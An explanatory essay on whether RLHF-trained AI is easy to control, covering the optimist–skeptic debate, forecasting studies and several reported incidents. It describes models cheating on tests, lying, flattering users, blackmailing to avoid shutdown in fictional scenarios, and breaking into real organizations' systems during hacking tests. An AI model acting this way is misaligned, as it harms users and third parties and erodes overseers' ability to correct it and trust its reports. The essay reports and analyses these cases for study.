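1. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person chooses the better one. Engineers collect thousands of these comparisons.
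2. The engineers use the comparisons to fit a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a score, r. They adjust it to reduce the loss −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the gap between the two scores into the probability that a person would choose the first answer.
3. They train the language model to write answers with high scores, minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The quantity to maximize, on average, is r − β log(p_new/p_old). Here p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the new and original models give to an answer, and β sets the size of the penalty.

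Suppose a woman who takes a blood thinner asks whether she can have ibuprofen for a headache. One answer warns her that the combination can cause bleeding and suggests calling a pharmacist. The other cheerfully tells her to go ahead. The rater prefers the warning. If the reward model scores the warning 1 and the cheerful answer 0, it gives the rater's choice a probability of 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Training therefore adjusts the reward model much more strongly in the second case.

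For the third step, suppose the original model gave the two answers equally often. The best policy then gives the warning 73% of the time when β is 1, and more than 99.99% of the time when β is 0.1. Engineers keep β above zero because the reward model only approximates the raters' judgments. A language model trained too strongly to maximize the reward model's scores will find strange answers that score well but that no rater would have chosen.

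### From InstructGPT to written principles

Paul Christiano and colleagues used human feedback training in 2017 to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, with about 900 human comparisons. The method became famous in 2022, when Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI successfully applied it to the language model GPT-3 in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers for the model to imitate, then ranked the answers it produced.

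Raters preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time. InstructGPT also made things up about half as often in tasks such as summarizing a text. The extra training took less than 2% of the computing power GPT-3 had needed. Optimists could reasonably conclude that alignment took little extra computing power and made the product better, so companies would want it for commercial reasons.

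InstructGPT had learned to produce answers its raters preferred and to follow users' instructions, which is narrower than behaving well. When users asked for abusive text, its output was more abusive than GPT-3's. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained in a similar way, to the public in November 2022.

Developers have since added so much to RLHF that "RLHF works" is now a claim about a changing mixture of methods. In 2022 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to written principles. A model then also makes many of the comparisons that people used to make. In 2024 OpenAI began training models to reason about the text of its safety rules before answering. Companies also reward models for passing automatic checks, such as the tests for a computer program. This improves the models' skills,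 but a model that passes the tests by cheating gets the same reward as one that writes a good program.

Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, listed the early results of this last kind of training in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on programming tests, and OpenAI's o3 lied a lot. Leike had still become more optimistic, and subtitled the essay "But it increasingly looks solvable".

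### "AI is easy to control"

*AI Is Easy to Control*, a 2023 essay by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, is the optimists' most influential statement. It puts the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%.

Skeptics start with the access engineers have to a neural network. Parents can't adjust the connections in a child's brain. They can only reward, punish and set an example, yet most children grow up reasonably decent. Engineers can read every number in a network, calculate which changes would improve its behavior and make them. They can also control everything the model sees, reset its memory, and run the same experiment thousands of times.

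Belrose and Pope think this access makes a hidden plot unlikely to survive training. Training should repurpose the parts of a network that work on a plot, since they could be doing something useful instead. They also argue that moral values must be fairly simple, since children learn them within a few years. In their view, an AI would therefore learn morality before it became dangerous, and would want to stay moral as it grew more capable. They add that each generation of controllable AI could help control the next.

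The skeptics dismiss jailbreaks, the prompts that users write to get around a model's restrictions, as evidence against their view. They argue that a jailbroken model is still under human control, though the human is the user rather than the developer. This is a fair reply to someone who fears that AI will act on its own, but it doesn't address the fear that a small group will use AI to make a pathogen.

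### Byrnes and Soares reply

Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, replied in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. He would expect trouble even if the technical problem were easy, because somebody would still build an AI that single-mindedly pursues a goal, perhaps to win a war, get rich, or see what happens. Whether people could defend themselves against it depends on regulation and on whether attack is easier than defense. Byrnes accepts that reasonable people can disagree about this, but he doesn't think careful thought could lead to an estimate as low as 1%.

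He also rejects the comparison with children. In his view, evolution gave people the drives that make them care about others, and parents deserve no more credit for those drives than for their children's four-chambered hearts. If he is right, the fact that most children turn out well is weak evidence about what rewards can do to a mind without those drives.

Byrnes's main objection is that the essay covers only systems like today's language models. A brain keeps changing as it thinks, so the results of testing a brain-like AI on Monday might no longer hold on Friday. People can also keep a secret wish for years without their brains turning it into something useful. Belrose replied that the argument holds for any system whose connections engineers can adjust directly, and that engineers can include continued learning in their tests. Byrnes concedes that many of the optimists' claims sound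 plausible for AI trained like current models, but he also finds some pessimistic accounts plausible. Much of their disagreement is therefore about what kind of AI people will build, which the record of RLHF can't settle.

Soares criticized the essay in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, which he wrote after skimming it. He compared its reasoning to that of someone who trains squirrels to reproduce and is reassured that none has invented birth control. Squirrels aren't clever enough to invent it, so their failure is no evidence of what cleverer squirrels would do. He also expects people who come to understand neural networks to learn how to make them more powerful before learning how to align them. And scientists' first theories often fail in new conditions, as Newton's mechanics did at very high speeds. Researchers can normally correct such a theory, but he thinks they would get no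 chance to correct a mistake about a superintelligence.

Pope answered that Soares had misread the essay's argument, which was that engineers can change a network precisely whether or not they understand how it works. Pope also thinks evolution is a useless guide to machine learning, because the features of evolution that led to contraception have no counterpart in how people train networks. Soares had complained that the essay confused knowing human values with caring about them. Pope replied that the essay's claim was that a network can easily build values into its decisions, so AI would become aligned before it could destroy civilization.

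Pope is right about the misreading, and his last point is more useful because evidence can support or undermine it. Models did learn early what people approve of, but their conduct since 2025 is mixed evidence on whether that knowledge governs their decisions.

### Optimists since 2025

Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his job in AI safety in December 2025 because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, he compares current models to "the world's smartest 12-year-old". He had expected more intense training to produce ruthless machines, but the models got better at doing what their developers intended.

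In one of Garriga-Alonso's examples, a model played a stock trader whose colleagues pressured it to make money and gave it a secret tip about a merger. It bought the shares. Garriga-Alonso thinks the colleagues were obviously hinting that it should. The model engaged in insider trading in almost 0% of cases when its instructions clearly discouraged it, and in almost 100% when they clearly encouraged it. In another study, researchers trained a model with a lie detector that reads its internal activity, and lies fell from 25% to 5%. These results support the view that models usually follow clear instructions, but they are less reassuring about situations the instructions don't cover.

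In *AI Alignment is the Default*, Decker goes further and argues that "an aligned AI is simply a capable one". Like LeCun, he compares alignment work to aviation safety. He expects that if AI destroys or enslaves humanity, it will be because people ordered it to.

Some experts with much higher estimates have also lowered them. David Dalrymple, who directs a research program at a British government agency, cut his probability of extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. Even the low end of his new range is five times Belrose and Pope's estimate.

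*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that more capable models are better aligned on several measures, but have not improved enough to match the higher stakes. To illustrate with invented numbers, if failures became half as common but the average failure did ten times as much damage, the failure rate alone would suggest progress even though expected damage had grown fivefold.

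### When both sides expected success

People concerned about AI often reply that they expected RLHF to work on weaker models, and they can cite a text published before ChatGPT existed as proof. In *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), the researcher Ajeya Cotra imagined a company that trains a powerful model called Alex with human feedback. Alex understands that it is in training, and it earns the most reward by appearing safe at all times while people remain in control. Both Cotra and the optimists would predict good behavior from a system like Alex, so observing it would not help determine which of them is right.

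If good behavior can't count against Cotra's theory, it can't count in its favor either, so she needs other evidence. The reply also works only for people who made the same prediction. Some people expected stranger behavior by now, such as models that were pleasant only in situations like those in their training, or that reasoned in a private code. On the whole, models have been more consistently humanlike than that. Several researchers who are concerned about AI risk accept this as good news but disagree about how much it should change estimates of that risk.

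Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in its alignment work, is concerned about AI risk, but in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* he calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". He worries about what happens when people can no longer check a model's work.

### The flattering GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they wrote. Some posted replies in which it applauded bad business plans or a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

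OpenAI explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the rewards that kept flattery in check. In terms of the three steps above, the reward model had learned what people like to hear. Some expert testers felt that the new model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no formal test for flattery. It released the model because its other tests looked good and users in a trial liked it.

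Skeptics can fairly call this trial and error at its best, since millions of people tried the product, noticed the fault and got it fixed within days. But writers concerned about AI risk had predicted that training on approval would produce this fault, and the company's tests still missed it. People caught it because the flattery was clumsy. A model that flattered its users more skillfully would have received even better ratings and fewer complaints.

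### How far a lesson spreads

Training covers only a small part of what a model will encounter, so its value depends on whether the lessons carry over. Jan Betley and colleagues reported a surprising case in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a programming request with code that has security holes and doesn't mention them. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, it gave malicious answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

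In a second version of the experiment, the user said he needed the insecure code for a computer security class. The model learned to write the same code but did not become malicious elsewhere. The model in the first version had apparently learned to act like someone who would secretly harm a user, not just to write bad code.

Optimists like this result because it suggests that a model's good qualities are connected, so training one should strengthen the others. Yudkowsky, one of the least optimistic people in the debate, called it possibly the best AI news of the year so far for much the same reason, and admitted he wouldn't have predicted it. The result alarms people worried about AI because a small set of bad examples could corrupt a well-behaved model, and its makers could do this by accident. It supports both readings, since if good qualities are connected, improving or damaging one can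 do the same to the others.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to use the connection to improve models' behavior. They started from a 2025 finding that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Anthropic brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero by training it on similar scenarios, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models did.

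In experiments on older models, Kutasov and colleagues got better results by training a model on a quite different task, advising people who faced ethical dilemmas. The model's own misconduct in the fictional scenarios fell to about zero. They attribute this to the advice teaching it ethical reasoning as well as correct answers. They also cut misconduct by more than a factor of three by training on stories about well-behaved AI combined with documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's account of how the model should act and why.

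An optimist can point to a known fault, a better method and a measured improvement, as in normal engineering. A concerned reader will notice that Sonnet 4.5 nearly passed the test without becoming equally trustworthy elsewhere. A low misconduct score is therefore weak evidence of trustworthiness unless we know how the developers achieved it.

### Break-ins during tests

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into the computers of three real organizations during tests of the models' hacking skills. The models' task was to find hidden text on a practice machine. They were told they had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's setup had left them connected. The company later found a fourth case, and a search of about 481 million transcripts revealed nothing else as serious.

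Claude Mythos 5 behaved the worst. It put a malicious package in the public repository that most Python programmers install software from. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used a password or key from one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation.

At first Anthropic largely took that reasoning at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos agreed the next day in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, where he saw a containment failure of the kind that ordinary security practice already addresses.

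By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the episode and edited what it saw to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm, but it kept attacking unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and had been reckless in pursuit of its task.

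The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. When researchers added hints that nobody had authorized the attack, it went ahead much less often. An unreleased research model eventually realized that its surroundings were real and stopped at once, though in most reruns it kept going.

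The rate of such conduct depends on which test runs one counts. The first three incidents came from 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. But in nearly all of those runs the model probably had no reason to leave the exercise, so the low rate reflects how seldom the situation arose. When Anthropic built a simulated test with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models were willing about 30% of the time. The newer models always correctly stated first that the test was a simulation, so their 30% may overstate what they would do to a real target.

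Skeptics can find a good deal of support here. The models never tried to hide what they had done and showed no goal beyond the exercise. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything, and the safeguards it had switched off for the tests would have blocked the three main incidents. Anthropic also published the Mythos 5 transcript and gave an outside group, METR, access to investigate, which looks much like the aviation safety that LeCun and Decker admire.

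But these models had already gone through the alignment training that optimists trust, and the company's checks before release had found no sign of misconduct this serious. The faulty internet connection was only part of the problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unauthorized actions in that test too. Such failures can also involve many copies acting together. In July, several hundred copies of models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software.

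The September findings also weaken one of Garriga-Alonso's arguments. He was reassured that models' written reasoning was mostly honest and never showed them planning to take over. Anthropic now thinks it should not have used what Claude wrote to make strong claims about what Claude believed. The findings also count against Decker's view that alignment and capability are the same thing, because Mythos 5 was one of Anthropic's most capable models and the worst behaved of those it tested.

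This behavior is closer to that of an employee who will do almost anything to finish an assignment, and it does not amount to wanting power. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) adds case studies of leading models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud while working on their own. These too are failures to respect limits, and they are serious in a system that runs for hours without supervision.

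### What daily reliability can show

Hundreds of millions of people use these models and most conversations go well, which is real evidence of how they behave in ordinary use. If a million independent trials contain no failures, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about three in a million. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters or fix a spreadsheet can reasonably expect it to keep behaving as it has.

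The rule holds only if future trials resemble past ones. In a billion polite conversations, a model has very few chances to gain a great deal by misbehaving, and perhaps someone could have stopped it every time. These conversations are some evidence that it would behave well when it had much to gain and nobody could stop it, but they don't prove it.

RLHF also depends on raters who can tell good work from bad. In the earlier example of the woman with the headache, the model learns to warn her if most raters know about blood thinners. If they don't, and 70% of them prefer the cheerful answer, the best fit scores that answer 0.85 higher, because σ(0.85) is about 70%. The model then learns to give dangerous advice, even though every step of the training works as designed. More comparisons from the same raters would only make the reward model's estimate of their preference more precise.

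Today a pharmacist could correct the mistake, but there may be no one who can correct an AI system whose work goes beyond what any expert can judge. Leike told Transformer early in 2026 that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models weren't really superhuman yet. Soares adds that some failures, such as an AI destroying the world, can never become training examples, because engineers can't wait for them to happen and then rate them as the worse answer.

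The optimists' best answer is that AI will help people judge such work. A trusted model can help them check a slightly more capable one, which can then help with the next. Researchers have tested the idea by asking non-experts to supervise a model that knows more than they do, with experts checking the results afterwards. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that the basic methods for this had worked better than he expected. But he also thinks a lot will start to break once models far exceed human ability.

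Garriga-Alonso compares the process to mathematical induction, with today's well-behaved models as the first step. In their debate, Hubinger objected that a misaligned model wouldn't need to seize power itself, because it could pass its aims on to its successor by doing subtly bad work when it helped to train it.

Such a chain depends on the reliability of each link. To use invented numbers, if each generation has a 99% chance of passing good aims to the next, the aims have an 82% chance of surviving 20 generations. If each has a 95% chance, that falls to 36%. These figures assume that nobody notices and repairs a bad link. People did notice and correct GPT-4o's flattery, but they could still recognize that behavior as bad.

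## Studies of skeptics and concerned forecasters arguing with each other

People who look at the same chatbots and break-ins still disagree about how much danger lies ahead, perhaps because they have never had to answer each other properly. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought the two sides together, given them reasons to argue seriously, and tracked their forecasts.

### The 2022 tournament

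The first attempt to have the two sides argue with each other was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Superforecasters and experts worked together and had incentives to share persuasive arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% and 2.13%, respectively.

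Critics doubted that the tournament had been a fair test of whether argument could change minds. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants were meeting the case for AI risk for the first time, and that a couple of months, split with a dozen other topics, was too little time to absorb it. One participant noticed that his teammates wrote less over the months. Another saw nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. If these critics were right, more time and better opponents should have brought the groups closer.

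### Eight weeks of argument

Rosenberg and colleagues ran an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would shift their views. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. The organizers found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

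The skeptics began by reading a series of essays on why this century might be the most important in history. Both groups then argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with an opponent, usually with a moderator. The median skeptic spent 80 hours over the eight weeks, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

All participants forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

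| | Skeptics, start | Skeptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The gap between the two groups' forecasts hardly closed, and it didn't depend on whether a few people might survive in remote places. When the organizers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the concerned group's median forecast was 32% and the skeptics' was 1%.

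The groups' estimates were much closer when they considered the next thousand years and a wider set of disasters, including a halving of the population and widespread misery. The concerned group gave such outcomes a 40% chance and the skeptics gave them 30%. But the concerned group expected most of this danger before 2100, while the skeptics spread it over the whole period. Several skeptics disliked being called skeptics. One wrote that governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity in the same way as to a 25% chance.

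Simple misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. In a survey at the end, participants listed the three best arguments on each side. Concerned participants correctly reported the skeptics' arguments that many things would all have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. Skeptics correctly reported the concerned group's arguments that alignment is technically difficult, that AI has progressed faster than people predicted, and that competition makes developers careless.

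A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that the skeptics' version of the concerned group's list left out its first point, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The point seems to come from only one person's survey answer, but a concerned participant called Teshi (all the names are aliases) had used it on the forum to explain the whole dispute. According to Teshi, skeptics multiply the chances of the events needed for extinction, while the concerned multiply the chances of the events needed for survival. With five events at 50% each, the skeptics' method gives a 3% chance of extinction and the concerned group's method gives 97%. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the two sides disagree about what happens if nobody does anything special.

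Small changes of mind are normal in adversarial collaborations. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects, mostly in psychology and economics. The scholars rarely gave up their theories, though many came away with a better idea of when each theory holds. One said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". Everyone who replied had finished a project or nearly finished one, so the survey leaves out the collaborations that broke down. These scholars also had an advantage over the AI forecasters because they could run a new experiment together and see the result, while most of the AI questions won't have an answer until 2030.

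### What moved the forecasts

Most of the drop in the concerned group's forecasts was due more to the news than to the skeptics. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. The group's median fell from 25% to 20% because the median participant made that change, and this person credited the unexpectedly serious public reaction to AI risk that spring, when GPT-4 had just come out and many leading figures in AI had signed a statement about the danger. Two others gave similar reasons, including one who lowered their forecast from 60% to 30%.

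When the organizers asked about particular policies, concerned forecasters often said the policies wouldn't change their estimates much. Several of them later changed their estimates because policymakers had started to pay attention, so people may not know very well what would change their minds.

One concerned participant lowered an estimate from 22.9% to 17.5%, a drop of nearly a quarter, because of a standard example: what *Homo sapiens* did to other human species. The participant had found evidence that the record was "substantially less bleak" than expected. This is the clearest case in the project of someone changing an estimate as a result of checking an example.

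One skeptic also became more concerned under the influence of an example, raising their forecast from 0.4% to 1.1%. This was partly out of worry about a period when AI systems would be gaining control over people but would not yet be clearly superior. The skeptic compared this period to the "Thucydides Trap", the idea that a ruling power and a rising one tend to go to war, as Sparta and Athens did.

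Another skeptic found a flaw in their own forecast of 0.000001% without learning anything new about AI. They thought there was about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change the forecast, and that any change would almost certainly be an increase. Someone who expects to raise a forecast later has a reason to raise it now. The skeptic multiplied the forecast by ten, and later, with very little logic by their own account, by ten again, which left it at one in a million.

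### The examples in use

Blake, a skeptic, answered the case for AI risk by listing earlier scares, including Y2K, the mass famine predicted in the 1968 book *The Population Bomb*, and the fear that Halley's Comet would poison the earth in 1910. Blake also listed nuclear war but admitted that it was too early to judge that one. Blake argued that these theories sounded reasonable to many people at the time but rested more on guesswork than on mathematics, and that the world turned out to be too complicated for them. Y2K fits this argument badly, because engineers could test for the fault in advance.

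Wesley, on the concerned side, relied on a different historical example. In an argument with a skeptic called Eve, Wesley wrote that AI wouldn't need unlimited goals to push humans aside, because *Homo sapiens* had pushed aside other human species without having such goals. On a call with Blake, Wesley also used two imaginary cases. One was an alien species, far more intelligent than humans, that needed a different atmosphere. The other was a driver on a highway whose accelerator had stuck. The driver was still steering and hadn't crashed yet, but Wesley thought a forecaster would be wrong to expect this to continue.

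Blake accepted the car comparison up to a point, but said that predicting extinction by 2100 is like predicting that the car will crash between mile markers 1 and 1.1. This was a good reply, because Wesley's example makes a crash likely without indicating when it would happen. Wesley could still ask why a skeptic who thinks the crash may come a little later should be calm about it.

Blake was counting past predictions, while Wesley was describing what a large difference in ability can do, so neither could use their cases to rebut the other's. A false alarm about a comet has no bearing on what happened to the Neanderthals, whose fate doesn't show how often theories about the future come true. Wesley said that reference classes are less useful on this subject than they usually are in forecasting.

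Eve used human feedback training as an example, much as Belrose and Pope did later that year. Eve argued that a language model already knows a lot about human intentions, and that engineers can check the answers its reward model rates highly to see whether it is pursuing the wrong goal. Wesley had already given the usual reply, that the difficulty is making a system care about what people meant. By late April the two had gone through, in a few messages, the same argument that Barnett and his critics would have in October.

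A conversation about insects went better. Claire, a skeptic, pointed out that people mostly leave ants alone. Blake had made a similar point about cockroaches, which nobody has tried to wipe out. Pascal, from the concerned group, asked whether it would matter if an AI could exterminate humanity with less than 0.1% of its resources. Flint, another skeptic, agreed that it would, and Claire conceded that people might get rid of ants if it took so few resources.

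Pascal then tried to work out when extermination would be so cheap. If AI made the world economy grow by 15% a year for 30 years, it would end up about 66 times larger, and Pascal doubted that extermination would be that cheap. At 30% a year the economy would be about 2,600 times larger, and Pascal thought it fairly likely. The three had moved from arguing over whether people resemble ants to asking how much power AI will control.

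### Whose change of mind would matter

The project mainly looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's view on the main dispute. Participants and organizers suggested about 250. The organizers turned the best into 33 questions that took ten minutes each and four that took about an hour, nearly all about events by 2030. For each question, participants gave the probability of a "yes" and the probability of catastrophe if the answer was "yes". Together with a person's overall forecast of catastrophe, these two numbers determine the probability of catastrophe if the answer is "no".

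Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question by its value of information. Suppose someone's forecast is p now and would be q after learning an answer. The size of that change is

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The value of information is the average of this quantity over "yes" and "no", weighted by how likely the person thinks each answer is. Dividing it by the value of asking an infallible oracle whether the catastrophe will happen gives a percentage. For example, suppose someone gives the catastrophe a 20% chance and a "yes" a 35% chance. If a "yes" would raise their forecast of catastrophe to 28% and a "no" would lower it to 15.7%, the question is worth about 2% as much as asking the oracle.

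On both sides, learning the answers to many popular questions would not change the median person's forecast of catastrophe. These questions included whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year and whether the government would require testing of AI systems. Better AI coding and new mathematical results would not change the median skeptic's forecast either. Among the questions about events by 2030, the one expected to change each side's forecasts most was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The table shows the median forecast of catastrophe after each answer.

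| Event by 2030 | Skeptics: if yes / if no | Share of oracle | Concerned: if yes / if no | Share of oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 1% / 0.02% | 1.15% | 28% / 16.7% | 0.43% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers say their estimate has halved | 0.10% / 0.10% | 0% | 6% / 32.4% | 2.43% |

This could be sound reasoning rather than tribal loyalty. If someone who reasons as you do changes their mind, they have probably seen something that would convince you too. Gus, a skeptic, said alignment researchers "seem to think very differently to me", so a change in their views would give Gus no reason to follow unless the grounds were good.

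Comparing how open the two groups are is unfair to the skeptics. The concerned appear more open because they would learn a little from superforecasters, while the median skeptic would learn nothing from alignment researchers. But the question about alignment researchers covers the case where they become less worried, and someone already at 0.1% has little room to lower their estimate. No question covered how skeptics would respond if those researchers became more worried. The samples are also tiny, with only seven skeptics and six concerned participants giving usable forecasts about the superforecasters.

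### Blake and Yael

The question that did most to bring the two sides together was whether, by the end of 2030, METR or a similar group will conclude from testing that the best AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median skeptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%.

Skeptics who distrusted theory were willing to learn from such a demonstration. Gus would have raised his estimate from 0.5% to 5%, and another skeptic, Kim, would have gone from 0.02% to 5%. But the skeptics thought a "yes" was very unlikely, so most of the expected agreement comes from a "no", which would make the concerned forecasters slightly less worried.

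Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the effect with Blake and Yael, the pair with the median result on this question.

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100, current forecast | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that the test finds the capabilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe if it does | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

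Averaging the last two gaps requires a single probability for the test's result, so the researchers take the geometric mean of the two people's odds. Blake's odds are 0.15/0.85 = 0.176 and Yael's are 0.315/0.685 = 0.460. The square root of their product is 0.285, which corresponds to a probability of 22.17%. The expected gap is 0.2217 × 30.3 + 0.7783 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points.

The published figure is 21.48, which does not follow exactly from these rounded inputs, probably because it mixes two scales. The project measures disagreement logarithmically, and on that scale the inputs give a fall of about 5.3%, close to the published 5.35%. Taking 5.35% off 22.7 gives 21.48. Measured directly in percentage points, the fall is about one point, or 4.6%. On either scale, the best question that 22 people could find in eight weeks would leave about 95% of this pair's disagreement in place.

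Even this small gain depends on whose probabilities one uses. With Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, so Yael has no reason to expect convergence. With Blake's 15%, it falls to 20.9 points, but only because Blake thinks the reassuring answer is more likely than Yael does.

### One event, opposite lessons

People in the same group often disagreed about what an event would mean. If the test found the dangerous capabilities, eight of the 11 concerned participants would worry more, but three would worry less. One of the three, Ume, would have cut their estimate from 60% to 3%. Ume reasoned that a dangerous system clever enough to escape would be foolish to show its abilities to testers, so a system that did show them probably meant no harm.

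The question about economic growth divided participants more evenly, although it was the most valuable question to the concerned group (worth about 9% as much as the oracle). If the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, ten participants would raise their estimates of catastrophe, eight would lower them and four would not change them. Two members of the concerned group would have moved in opposite directions. Vincent thought such growth would mean AI was powerful enough to be dangerous, and would have gone up to 60%. Stella would have gone down to 1%, because she thought it would mean people had learned to control such AI.

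Skeptics and concerned forecasters may also read the same question differently. Alex Lawsen, who commented on the project, pointed out that someone who expects dangerous AI may hear "an AI resists being shut down" and imagine a system defying governments, while a skeptic imagines a technicality. One of the project's questions counted autonomous hacking as power-seeking behavior if the developer then tried to disable or destroy the system. In the 2026 break-ins, Claude models did hack real companies, but testers had told them to attack practice machines, so a skeptic and a concerned reader could easily disagree about whether this was power-seeking.

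Forecasts about hypothetical events are also unstable. One question was about two incidents in which AI kills large and growing numbers of people by 2030. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on it, their median estimate of catastrophe after such incidents was 37%. When they spent an hour on a version of the same question, the median was 17%, lower than their estimate without any incidents. Perhaps they had thought about how governments would react, but answers that change this much are a poor guide to what people would conclude if the events happened.

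### Reading evidence through prior belief

In the classic experiment on this kind of reading, published in 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper had 48 students read about two invented studies of whether the death penalty deters murder. Half of the students supported the penalty and half opposed it. One study compared murder rates before and after states adopted the penalty, and the other compared neighboring states with different laws. For some students the before-and-after study favored deterrence, and for others the neighboring-states study did.

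Students on each side found the study that agreed with them more convincing and criticized the other, whichever method it had used. After reading both, they reported becoming more confident in their original view, so the same mixed evidence had apparently moved the two sides further apart.

Later work supports the first finding, that people judge evidence by what they already believe, much better than the second, that reading the evidence hardens their views. Arthur Miller and colleagues repeated the experiment in the early 1990s. Their students also preferred evidence that fit their views and said that those views had hardened, but direct measurements before and after showed little hardening. In 2020 Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock reported three large survey experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. On average, people on both sides moved slightly toward the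 evidence they read, even when they disliked it.

The AI forecasters fit this later picture. Nobody in the concerned group became more worried after eight weeks of skeptical argument, and the skeptics' median barely changed. Uneven scrutiny can be reasonable, since a person with good earlier evidence is right to look hard at a surprising result. It becomes a fault when someone excuses a weakness in a study that supports their view but rejects an opposing study for the same weakness. In a 1984 follow-up, Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston found that telling people to be fair did little to prevent this. It worked much better to ask them whether they would have judged the same study the same way if it had found the opposite result.

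Familiarity with AI risk may also limit how much people change their views, as it did in a March 2026 study of public events on the subject. All 22 of the Forecasting Research Institute's participants already knew the arguments, because the skeptics had been through the tournament and most of the concerned participants had worked on the problem. The small changes in their views may be a poor guide to how newcomers would respond.

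### The experiment that is missing

People who persistently disagree about AI clearly argue from different examples. We can't tell from the 2023 project whether the examples cause the disagreement, because participants had chosen them before it began. Someone who has already decided that AI is dangerous will naturally find extinct mammals a good comparison. A third factor could also explain both the examples and the forecasts. The organizers noticed that skeptics were better at meeting deadlines and answering email, and wondered whether the groups differed in personality.

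One commenter on the Institute's summary offered a simpler explanation for the concerned group's long theoretical arguments. People who expect the future to be like the past can point to the past, but people who expect a break with it have to explain why, which takes more steps. Another replied that such arguments are still unreliable, because long chains of reasoning about the future usually turn out to be wrong.

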